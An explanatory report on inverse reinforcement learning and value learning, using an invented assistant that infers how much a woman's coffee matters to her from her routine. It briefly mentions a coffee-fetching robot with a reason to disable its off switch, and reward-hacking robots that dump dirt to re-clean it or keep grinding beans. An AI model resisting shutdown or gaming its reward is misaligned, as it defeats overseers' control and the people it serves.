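# Learning human values from observed behaviour: what a coffee-making routine tells an assistant and what it leaves out

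## The coffee example and the terms it needs

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to work out what people care about, often from what they do, so that machines can act on their behalf. In this report's example, an assistant, perhaps a household robot or a program connected to a kitchen camera, watches a woman called Ana make her morning coffee. The assistant has to work out how much the coffee matters to her and what else matters to her that it cannot see.

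Ana and her figures are invented. The assistant has watched her on 72 mornings. On 60 ordinary mornings, coffee took 7 minutes to make, and she made it on 58 of them. On the other 12, the grinder was broken and coffee took 20 minutes, and she made it on 6. The assistant has no other information about her, because nobody has asked her anything and she hasn't explained her choices. We will also measure what things are worth to her in minutes of effort, since the assistant can see how many minutes she spends.

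### Wanting coffee and serving the want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) also used coffee as an example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to show why a robot shouldn't adopt a person's goals as its own. Human behaviour often conveys a desire for coffee, they noted, especially in the morning, and a robot could learn of this desire through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers goals from behaviour. But, they wrote, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that adopted Ana's goals as its own would make a cup and keep it. They thought this flaw was easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, to do as well as possible by the human's standards. Observation then changes only the robot's estimate of those standards.

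This is an early published use of the example, though not the first. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the paper's four authors, gave a version a year earlier in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his version, a domestic robot sees someone crawl out of bed, grind up "brown round things in a very noisy machine", do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what humans value in the morning. Ana's assistant has less evidence, because its record has no column for whether she seemed happy.

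Russell uses his other coffee example, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, to make a separate point about control. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

The 2016 paper formalises the difference between wanting and serving as a game in which the two players, a human and a robot, receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the state of the world, on what each player does, and on a parameter θ (theta) that stands for what the human cares about. The human knows θ and the robot does not. In a newsletter on Russell's work, Rohin Shah points out that this removes the problem because both players are part of the world that the payoff describes. The payoff can therefore be high when the human drinks coffee without being high when the robot does.

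An assistant can know that Ana wants coffee without knowing how much she wants it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes the robot in this research as discovering "how important coffee is" to the person and then making it before she asks. An assistant that acts unprompted needs to know how important coffee is, because it will eventually have to decide when coffee is no longer worth the trouble. Shah imagines someone who asks for a cup, wrongly believing that a café is nearby. The agent should come back with a question rather than travel hundreds of miles or spend hundreds of dollars.

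### The kitchen as a decision problem

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, lists the five parts of such a process: states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

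A state is the situation at a given moment. Two starting states are enough for Ana's example, an ordinary morning and a morning with a broken grinder. An action is something she can do in a state, here making coffee or skipping it. The transition function gives the state that follows each action. If Ana makes coffee, in the next state she has a cup and has spent 7 or 20 minutes. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. It has no effect when Ana makes a single choice and gets her cup immediately, but it would matter if the coffee's benefit came later, in a meeting at eleven.

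A policy is a rule for what a person does in each state, and it can assign a probability to each action. Watching someone can reveal at most their policy, and a finite record only samples it. For example, a woman with a 40 per cent chance of making coffee on each broken-grinder morning could easily make six cups in twelve mornings, as Ana did. A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person. In the simplest one for this kitchen, Ana's reward is *v* minutes for a cup of coffee, minus the minutes of effort it takes.

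| State | Action | Policy, estimated from the record | Reward, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | Make coffee | 97% | *v* − 7 |
| Ordinary morning | Skip it | 3% | 0 |
| Grinder broken | Make coffee | 50% | *v* − 20 |
| Grinder broken | Skip it | 50% | 0 |

The assistant can fill in the third column by counting. The unknown in the fourth column is what it is after.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this. Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, he and Andrew Ng gave it its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021) note in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* that the name covers both this problem and the methods for solving it.

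According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to infer reward functions both to model how humans and animals learn and to build machines that behave successfully in some domain. They also thought a reward function often gives a "much more parsimonious" description of behaviour than a policy does. A reward function can cover situations that the policy doesn't. Suppose the kettle fails as well, and coffee now takes 35 minutes. The policy in the table has no row for such a morning, so an assistant that only copied it would have nothing to follow. The reward function still applies, because making coffee is now worth *v* − 35, and anyone who knows *v* can tell whether Ana would gain by it. This holds only if the cup is worth as much to her as it was on earlier mornings.

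The word "optimal" in the definition makes a strong assumption, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. The method treats the person as an expert, whose policy picks the actions that bring the most reward over time. Ana cannot be an expert in this sense if the table is right. On ordinary mornings, a perfect maximiser would always make coffee if *v* were above 7 and never make it if *v* were below 7. She would vary her choice only if the two options were exactly equal, which requires *v* to be exactly 7. By the same reasoning, Ana's mixed behaviour with the broken grinder requires *v* to be exactly 20, and *v* cannot have both values.

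So either Ana sometimes picks the worse option, or the mornings differ in ways the record leaves out. Perhaps she overslept twice, or planned to buy a cup at the station. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises the early methods on both points, because demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the recorded features miss things the person cared about. Later IRL methods therefore assume only that behaviour is approximately optimal. Any estimate of *v* depends heavily on how they quantify "approximately".

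### Four words that are easy to confuse

A routine is a sequence of actions that someone repeats in the same setting. For example, Ana fills the kettle, grinds the beans, pours the water and takes her cup to the window. This description leaves out her motive, so it would be the same whether she loves coffee or makes it without thinking.

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Suppose Ana owns a blue mug and a white one, and takes the blue one whenever both are clean. On the usual reading, she prefers the blue mug, although scholars disagree about whether a preference is something in her mind or only the pattern in her choices.

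A value is something a person cares about, whether or not any choice has shown it. Ana might care about her sister, who lives three hours away, even though nothing she does in the kitchen shows it. Values are also usually broader than preferences. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, bases its tests on this difference. In the study, preferences are specific to a task and point to a particular action, such as choosing the vegan option, while values are general goals. Universalism, for example, might lead a shopper to choose a local business, an eco-friendly product or one that lasts longer. Because a value can lead to different purchases and a purchase can serve different values, neither can be inferred from the other with certainty.

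(Reinforcement learning has a technical sense of "value" as well: the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. Ana's concern for her sister is not a value of that kind.)

Importance is how much a person would give up for something, and it can differ greatly from frequency. Ana reaches for the blue mug every day, but when it is dirty she takes the white one rather than spend half a minute washing it. She visits her sister once a year, on her birthday, and drives six hours there and back. An assistant that ranked her concerns by counting would put the mug ahead by 365 to 1. Yet she would give up less than half a minute for the mug on any one morning, and at least six hours for the visit. Even over a whole year, the mug comes to about three hours at most. Her 58 cups of coffee on ordinary mornings are also only a count, so they don't show whether coffee is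 closer in importance to the mug or to the visit.

### Why researchers turned to behaviour

Russell based a general proposal for AI on learning from what people do. He set it out as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

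The first principle generalises the fix for the coffee robot. The second gives the machine a reason to defer to people. A later article in Quanta Magazine explains it with a robot deciding whether to book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. If it lets her decide, she will refuse whenever the booking would be worth less than nothing to her. If every value in the range is equally likely, her veto raises the average from +10 to +18. This calculation assumes that she knows what the booking is worth to her and that asking her has no downside. A robot already certain of the answer would gain nothing by consulting her.

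The third principle is the one that concerns Ana, and it is broader than it may sound. In the 2015 interview, Russell counted books, films and the web as evidence, including records of "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why", and speech is also behaviour. The 72 mornings of coffee are a very small part of the evidence he had in mind, and the principle does not imply that one person's kitchen routine is enough. His 2016 article in Scientific American described machines learning about human "values" from people's choices, but by 2019 the word was "preferences". A choice between two mugs is direct evidence of a preference and much weaker evidence of a value, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the field for treating preferences as a substitute for values.

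Learning from behaviour is attractive because people are bad at writing down their goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a vacuum robot from Russell's textbook. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, for ever. Everyday requests go wrong in the same way. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher quoted in the later Quanta article, observes that people asked what they want from a self-driving car will say that it should avoid collisions. A car that gives this too much weight drives slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind one that had stopped for something like a plastic bag. The passengers also wanted a reasonably quick and comfortable trip, but didn't think to say so.

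Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, provide some experimental evidence for this. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the AI model received a person's past choices, another received the written instructions, and both predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the copy with the instructions, and as few as two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The difference was mostly due to how people wrote their instructions, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choice data. When people could pick which copy would act for them, they chose the better one no more reliably than chance.

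Three percentage points is a small margin, and the written instructions worked better for about a quarter of the subjects. The test also favoured choices, because it measured success by whether the AI could predict more choices of the same kind. It could not show whether people would stand by what they chose. In the Scientific American article that proposed learning values from choices, Russell himself wrote that humans are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their actions do not always reflect their values.

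## How repeated behaviour can show what matters to someone

If Ana sometimes picks the worse option, the assistant needs a rule for how often she does so. A common one is the noisy-rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. In Ana's kitchen it comes down to one line:

ln(chance of making coffee ÷ chance of skipping it) = *b*(*v* − *c*)

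The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that she makes coffee. On the right, *v* is what a cup is worth to her and *c* is what she gives up to have it, both in minutes, and *b* measures how reliably she chooses the option with the higher net value. If *b* were 0, she would make coffee on half of all mornings, whatever it was worth. The larger *b* is, the closer she comes to always choosing the better option. Skipping coffee has a value of 0. This choice of zero is harmless because *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proves that adding the same constant to every reward changes no one's best choice.

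The formula comes from psychology and economics. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) credits the general idea to Luce (1959) and this version, the logit model, to McFadden (1974). Economists also have another explanation for the randomness, which leaves the arithmetic unchanged. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, they assume that a person always picks the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, so her choices only look random from outside. On that reading, Ana had good reasons for skipping coffee on two ordinary mornings, and a low *b* would mostly reflect the assistant's ignorance.

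### Sixty mornings at one cost

On the 60 ordinary mornings, Ana made coffee 58 times and skipped it twice. The odds are 58 to 2, or 29, and ln 29 is 3.37. Making coffee took 7 minutes, so *b*(*v* − 7) = 3.37.

This is one equation with two unknowns. If *b* is 1, then *v* is 10.4 minutes, and coffee is only just worth the trouble. If *b* is 0.1, then *v* is 40.7 minutes, and Ana would gain from making coffee even if it took half an hour. Both solutions fit the 60 mornings perfectly, and so does every solution in between.

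Watching for longer gives the assistant a more precise estimate of how often Ana makes 7-minute coffee, but not of how much a cup matters to her. Suppose it saw 600 ordinary mornings and she made coffee on 580 of them. The odds are still 29, so the equation is the same as before. The only change is in the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For log-odds it is approximately the square root of (1 ÷ mornings with coffee + 1 ÷ mornings without), and it falls from 0.72 to 0.23. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Ana's underlying rate narrows from about 88–99 per cent with 60 mornings to about 95–98 per cent with 600. The assistant still can't tell whether a cup is worth 10 minutes to her or 40.

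People treat repetition as a sign of liking, and they have some reason to. In one experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare imaginary choosers. The participants judged that someone who had made the same choice several times liked the item more than someone who had made it once. The noisy-rational model predicts this judgement, whereas a model of perfect maximisers predicts no difference. A single choice could be a fluke, so a run of identical choices raises the estimated rate of choosing the item, and if *b* is fixed, a higher rate means a higher value. Ana's extra 540 mornings are different because they leave the rate unchanged.

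### Twelve mornings at another cost

The 12 mornings with a broken grinder give a second equation. Coffee took 20 minutes on those mornings, and Ana made it on 6 of them. The odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so *b*(*v* − 20) = 0. Unless *b* is 0, *v* must be 20 minutes. Putting that into the first equation gives *b* = 3.37 ÷ 13 = 0.26, so every extra 2.7 minutes halves the odds that she makes coffee.

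| *b* | *v*, in minutes | Chance of coffee at 7 minutes | Chance of coffee at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 97% | under 0.01% |
| 0.26 | 20 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40.7 | 97% | 89% |

All three rows fit the ordinary mornings equally well, but they give different predictions for the 12 mornings when the grinder was broken. If the first row were correct, Ana would almost certainly have made no coffee on those mornings, whereas under the third she would have made it on 10 or 11 of them.

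Six cups in twelve mornings are compatible with a true rate of about 25 to 75 per cent, which would put *v* between about 17 and 26 minutes. More ordinary mornings would barely narrow this range. Ten times as many broken-grinder mornings, again split evenly, would cut the standard error of *v* from about 2.2 minutes to 0.7.

The mornings when Ana skipped coffee are as useful here as the mornings when she made it. If she had made coffee on all 12 mornings, the assistant could only have concluded that a cup is worth well over 20 minutes to her. If she had made none, it would have known only that the value lies between 7 and 20 minutes.

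With both numbers, the assistant can also predict what Ana will do when coffee takes a length of time it has never observed. If the kettle fails too and coffee takes 35 minutes, the log-odds are 0.26 × (20 − 35), or −3.9, which gives about a 2 per cent chance that she makes it. This assumes that *b* and *v* stay the same from one kind of morning to another and that she isn't making coffee out of habit. The 20 minutes can also be interpreted in other ways. Whatever the exact figure, how often Ana makes coffee depends on both how long it takes and how much she values it, so her frequency at one preparation time can't separate the two. Coffee's importance to her shows in how much time she will give up for it, as the preparation gets longer, before she starts going without.

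Economists have the same problem when a price rarely changes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data can't show directly what a cut would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used a model of how people own and trade cars to estimate owners' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated lower rates. The results of such a model depend on its assumptions about how people choose, just as the assistant's conclusions would if it assumed a value for *b* and never saw the grinder break.

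### Infants, students and mink

People seem to infer how much a goal matters to someone from the effort spent on it, even before they can walk. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with 80 infants in all. In the first, 24 infants watched animations in which a character could jump a barrier to reach one of two targets. For one target, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. Both targets then appeared at equal distances on flat ground, and the character went to one of them.

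Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 24 infants looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach, and 21.8 seconds when it chose the other. But higher barriers also need longer and faster jumps, so the infants might have been tracking something other than effort. Liu and colleagues therefore used ramps of different steepness in a second experiment and gaps of different widths in a third. The pattern held, with averages of 27.0 and 21.6 seconds across all three experiments.

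The character reached both targets equally often and its jumps took equally long, so the infants couldn't have inferred its preference from frequency or duration. Liu and colleagues think infants assume that an agent maximises reward minus cost, which is the *v* − *c* of Ana's model, and work backwards from its actions to what it wants. The infants expected the character to prefer one target, but their looking times don't show how strong they thought the preference was.

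Working backwards from what people do to what matters to them makes sense only if people avoid needless effort. Slightly older infants also appear to expect this. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds when a character took the harder of two routes to the same goal and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

Adults can make much finer distinctions. Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates 47 cards, each showing what somebody had chosen from a few options. For half the students the options were bags of sweets, and for the other half, sets of electric shocks. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked, or could tolerate, a particular item X. Among the sweets, the top card showed someone who took a single piece of X and gave up a bag of four other sweets. A card near the bottom showed someone who took X along with three other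 sweets and gave up only one sweet.

The noisy-rational model predicted the students' average order almost perfectly for sweets, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be complete agreement), and well for shocks, at 0.90. It calculates how likely the choice would have been if the person had cared less about X. Nearly anyone would take four sweets over one, so that choice is weak evidence of how much someone cares about X. Ana's 7-minute coffee is rather similar, since plenty of people who like coffee only mildly would spend 7 minutes on a cup. When Jern and colleagues replaced the exponential rule with two other common rules, the results for sweets barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.96, but the simpler of the two did worse on shocks, at 0.71.

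These experiments show that people make this inference naturally. The choosers were imaginary, however, so there were no real preferences to check the inference against. Testing whether it is correct requires real choosers and a separate indication of how much something matters to them.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) reported a study of caged mink in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes how they kept eight males and eight females singly, each in an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven extra compartments. One compartment led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Others held a nest of hay, toys such as tennis balls, a plastic tunnel, a raised platform, or a changing supply of new objects such as traffic cones. The last was empty, to test how much the animals would do for extra space alone. The researchers weighted the doors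 at six levels, from zero to 1.25 kilograms, for a week each.

This is a consumer-demand test, in which the weight of the door stands in for price. Mason and colleagues used it to calculate four economic measures of value, each of which has an equivalent for Ana.

| Measure | Definition | Ana's coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | The highest price paid | At least 20 minutes |
| Total expenditure | Total effort spent in a given time | 6.8 minutes per ordinary morning, 10 per broken-grinder morning |
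| Consumer surplus | Area under the demand curve, above the price paid | About 13 minutes per ordinary morning, on the fitted model |
| Price elasticity | Slope of purchases against price, both on logarithmic scales | −0.63 |

An elasticity of −0.63 means that a 1 per cent rise in the time each cup takes goes with a fall of about 0.63 per cent in the number of cups. Because the number of cups falls proportionally less than the time per cup rises, Ana spends more time on coffee per morning when the grinder is broken, even though she drinks less of it.

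The pool came first on all four measures. Science News' *Consumer survey* reported that the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay nest, their second choice. The measures won't always agree, though. *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, a conference abstract by Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough on the same line of work, notes that elasticity was influenced by how much effort a resource took to begin with. An assistant should therefore be wary of using elasticity to compare Ana's coffee with something that normally takes an hour.

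The separate sign was cortisol, a stress hormone. When Mason and colleagues shut 14 mink out of the pool for 24 hours, the cortisol in the animals' urine rose by 34 per cent. Taking away their food raised it by 50 per cent, while closing the hay nest or the empty compartment did not raise it. So the animals showed signs of stress when they lost the thing they had worked hardest to reach. Two details weaken this evidence a little. The animals whose cortisol rose most also tended to become more active, so some of the rise may reflect exertion. The manuscript also reports no significant difference between the responses to losing the pool and losing food, but the test result it gives (t = 2.47) would normally be significant with 14 animals and may be a misprint.

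The mink lived in the apparatus around the clock and had nowhere else to swim, but Ana can buy a coffee at the station. The minutes she is willing to spend making one at home may therefore understate how much she cares about having it.

### Watching more than one task

Grinders rarely break, but an assistant that lives with Ana sees her do many other things, each with its own drawbacks, and researchers have tried to use this variety. Amin and colleagues split a person's reward in any task into two parts. The first, *R*, is specific to the task and is given to the machine. The second, θ, applies to every task, and the machine has to infer it. In their example, a person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues, while also wanting to stay healthy, avoid financial trouble and behave morally and legally.

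Watching one task can't reveal θ, because infinitely many versions of θ would produce the same behaviour. But if the machine can choose the tasks, it can find θ quickly by altering *R* and seeing when the person's behaviour changes. Suppose that Ana always chose the better option and the assistant knew that a cup was worth between 0 and 64 minutes to her. It could see what she does when coffee takes 32 minutes, then try 16 or 48 depending on her choice, halving the range each morning. After six mornings the range would be one minute wide. Because Ana's choices are actually noisy, the assistant would need several mornings at each preparation time, but it would still learn far more than it did from 60 mornings at 7 minutes.

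*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to the person's surroundings. The learner picks new environments where the person's behaviour should be especially informative, which can make its estimate of the reward more precise and robust. The tests used simulated mazes and simulated robot bodies. Ana's kitchen also became an informative environment when her grinder broke, though this happened by chance.

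The guarantee is weaker when the machine cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues note that if the tasks are all alike, the machine learns little about θ, but it doesn't need to know much because it can copy what the person did the first time. On an unfamiliar task, it will probably make a mistake and learn from it. They prove that the number of serious mistakes has an upper limit, and that this limit grows roughly with the square of the number of features in θ. But the method needs a person to check the machine's plan for each task and demonstrate the best behaviour whenever the plan is bad, which Ana has never agreed to do.

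Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, dropped that requirement. In their version, observational repeated IRL, the robot only watches, and it doesn't know how much the person cares about each task. The reward in task *i* becomes θ + *k*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *k*ᵢ is the unknown weight the person gives to getting that task done. They imagine a robot that notices a person's shoulder trouble during stretching exercises and takes it into account when suggesting where to keep the cooking utensils.

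In Ana's home, the assistant might know that coffee is finished when there is a cup and that ironing is finished when the shirt is smooth, without knowing how much she cares about either. If she also gives up on ironing and watering the plants whenever they take much longer than usual, a general dislike of slow chores, which belongs in θ, could explain the six skipped coffees. If she finishes every other slow chore, the skipped coffees are better evidence of how much she cares about coffee. The assistant could not tell these two explanations apart by watching more 7-minute mornings, however many it saw.

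To find θ and the weights together, Woodworth and colleagues look for the simplest set of preferences under which the person's actual behaviour scores higher than the alternatives. The margin must be wider for alternatives that differ more from what the person did. The method allows some violations, since people don't always choose well.

Woodworth and colleagues tested their algorithm on four people in their early twenties, who did short exercise sessions with a robot about twice a day for five days. Participants could choose from 16 exercises and could ignore a physical therapist's advice, which changed between sessions. With data from more sessions, the algorithm got better at predicting how long the next one would last, though with diminishing returns. It also learned that one participant preferred to stand and liked back exercises. This is weak evidence for a household assistant, because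 all the tasks were exercises and the paper used cooking only as an illustration. The researchers could also test only the predictions, not the preferences themselves, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences.

The largest published application that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies has much more variety. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function to 110 million Google Maps trips, in which travellers traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A traveller who takes a longer road to avoid a hill gives something up, as Ana does when she spends 20 minutes on coffee.

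### Comparing one minute with another

I think minutes can't be used to compare how much something matters to different people, because the same amount of time can matter more to one person than to another. Twenty minutes might be most of the morning to Ana and nothing to her retired neighbour. If both make coffee half the time when it takes 20 minutes, it doesn't follow that coffee matters equally to them. The noisy-rational model has no way to convert one person's minutes into another's.

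How much effort an action takes depends on both the agent and the situation, according to Liu and colleagues. An onlooker can easily confuse how hard an action is with how much the agent wants the result. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* acknowledges that the toddlers in its study may have been responding to how hard a character's climb was, or may have inferred from the harder climb that the character had a stronger desire to get up the hill.

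Comparing how much things matter to one person requires less information than comparing across people. Ana gives up her own time for her coffee, her blue mug and the drive to her sister, so the assistant can rank them without knowing how much anyone else would value that time. Similarly, in the mink experiment, a door weighing 1.25 kilograms was harder for a small animal to push than for a large one, but each mink faced the same range of weights for every compartment, so its own ranking of the compartments was still meaningful.

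Differences between days are harder to account for. Suppose Ana is in a rush on half of her mornings, and a minute then matters twice as much to her as on a calm one. With the grinder broken, coffee takes 20 minutes, which on a rushed morning matter as much to her as 40 calm minutes. If she made it on the six calm mornings and skipped it on the six rushed ones, her choices were consistent, and a cup could be worth anything between 20 and 40 calm minutes to her.

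Rushed mornings that are spread evenly mostly make Ana look less reliable than she is, which lowers *b*. The problem is worse if the grinder broke during her busiest fortnight, because the assistant would treat minutes that were unusually scarce as ordinary ones, and its estimate of 20 would be too low. The assistant could reduce this error by noting when she has to leave the house and comparing only mornings with similar deadlines.

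Ana may be giving up more than time. *Dangerous Ground* (2022), a study of how infants understand danger, gives the example of a parent who chases a child along the edge of a cliff and accepts the danger because the child's safety matters so much. The parent's effort is small compared with the danger. Similarly, if the grinder is broken and grinding the beans by hand hurts Ana's wrist, she gives up 20 minutes and accepts a sore wrist for each cup, so the coffee is worth more to her than 20 minutes.

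## Why different values fit the same routine

Suppose the noisy-rational model describes Ana correctly, and the assistant has watched her long enough to know her odds exactly. It then knows that a cup of home-made coffee is worth 20 minutes to her. It still doesn't know her reward function, because many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation that different values can fit the same behaviour back to Russell's 1998 paper. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when even unlimited data only narrows it down to a group of candidates. If Ana chose badly, the group would be larger still. Even when she chooses well, some candidates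 would lead the assistant to treat her quite differently than other candidates would.

### Differences that never show

Some candidates describe the same wants in different numbers. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, like adding a constant, leaves a perfect maximiser's choices unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Ana's choices are noisy, so doubling her rewards would make her more consistent unless *b* were halved too. Measuring rewards in minutes of effort fixes the scale by setting the penalty for one minute at 1.

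A less obvious kind of harmless change comes from the training of machines. Engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards along the way, which is called shaping, and this can backfire. A kitchen robot that earned 5 points every time it ground some beans would do well to keep grinding and never brew anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The safe ones have this form:

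*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the state before action *a*, *s*′ is the state after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. Φ (phi) is the potential, which assigns a number to each state. Any numbers will do, except that a final state must have a potential of 0. Suppose "beans ground" has a potential of 5, every other state has 0, and γ is 1 because the whole process takes only minutes. Grinding the beans now adds 5 to the reward, and leaving that state to brew the coffee subtracts 5. The total reward for making a cup is unchanged, so the robot has no reason to grind more beans than it needs.

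For a noisy-rational person, potentials account for all of the ambiguity. If *b*, the discount factor and the consequences of each action are known, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if there is some potential for which

*r*₂(*s*, *a*) = *r*₁(*s*, *a*) + γE[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

in every state and for every action, where E is the average over the states that might follow. Cao and colleagues proved this for IRL. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with the equivalent result in 2002.

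Cao and colleagues also give a count that makes the theorem plausible. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward function contains *n* × *k* numbers. A policy contains only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves *n* numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each state. Ana has two kinds of morning and two actions, so her reward function contains four numbers, and her behaviour determines only two. The other two are how good each kind of morning is for her, whatever she does about coffee.

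The assistant has been setting these two numbers by giving a skipped coffee a reward of 0 on both kinds of morning. Economists call an action whose reward the modeller supplies an anchor action, and here that action is skipping coffee. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model. Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction" on which preferences the model can represent.

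I think that is right for predicting whether Ana makes coffee, but it can mislead an assistant that can change which kind of morning she gets. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to repair the grinder. If skipping coffee is assigned a value of 0, an ordinary morning with coffee is worth 13 minutes to her and a broken-grinder morning is worth 0, so the repair looks like a gain. But perhaps she enjoys the quiet when the grinder is broken, and the quiet is worth 15 minutes to her whether or not she makes coffee. She would make the same choices, but the repair would leave her 2 minutes worse off each morning.

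### Two readings of one cup

The same problem arises with the coffee. On reading A, a cup is worth 20 minutes to Ana, and making it is worth nothing. On reading B, the cup is worth 8 minutes and making it is worth 12, perhaps because she likes the smell of the grounds and having something to do with her hands before anyone needs her. We assume this pleasure is the same whether the coffee takes 7 minutes or 20.

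| What happens | Net value on reading A | Net value on reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes coffee in 7 minutes | 20 − 7 = 13 | 8 + 12 − 7 = 13 |
| Ana makes coffee in 20 minutes | 20 − 20 = 0 | 8 + 12 − 20 = 0 |
| Ana makes coffee in 35 minutes | 20 − 35 = −15 | 8 + 12 − 35 = −15 |
| The assistant serves her a cup | 20 | 8 |
| Ana fetches a cup from a café, 10 minutes in all | 20 − 10 = 10 | 8 − 10 = −2 |

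The first two rows cover everything the assistant has seen. The predictions of readings A and B match in both rows, so her 58 cups and her 6 cups are as likely under A as under B. The predictions would also match for any other preparation time, including the 35 minutes in the third row.

The two readings give different results once the assistant starts to help. Suppose that on an ordinary morning it brings Ana a cup of coffee before she gets up, and she drinks it instead of making her own. On reading A, she gets a benefit worth 20 minutes instead of a net 13, so she gains 7. On reading B, she gets 8 instead of 13, so she loses 5, because the assistant has taken away the part of the routine she liked best.

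The theorem about potentials explains why A and B fit the record equally well but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. If the state "coffee ready" has a potential of 12 minutes, making coffee earns 12 more than on reading A and drinking it earns 12 less, which turns A into B. In the kitchen the assistant has observed, the two readings differ only by this potential, so they must lead to the same behaviour. But the potential would give Ana the 12 minutes whenever coffee was ready, no matter who had made it, while she gets the pleasure of making coffee only when she makes it herself. Once someone else can make her coffee, A and B differ by more than a potential, so the theorem no longer guarantees the same behaviour.

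Skalse and colleagues also show that behaviour places no limit on the rewards for transitions that cannot occur. In the 72 mornings, no cup appeared unless Ana made it. The reward for a cup that appears without her making it could therefore be 20, 8 or anything else, and her record would look the same.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the assistant is used for. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless for a particular use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer. By that test, the assistant can safely predict whether Ana will make coffee when it takes 35 minutes. It can also safely serve her on mornings when the grinder is broken, because her own coffee is then worth a net 0 to her and a served cup is a gain of 20 on reading A and 8 on reading B. The ambiguity does harm only if the assistant has to decide whether to serve her on ordinary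 mornings. If it thinks A and B are equally likely, serving her gains an average of 1 minute, which is too little to justify a one-in-two chance of making her morning worse.

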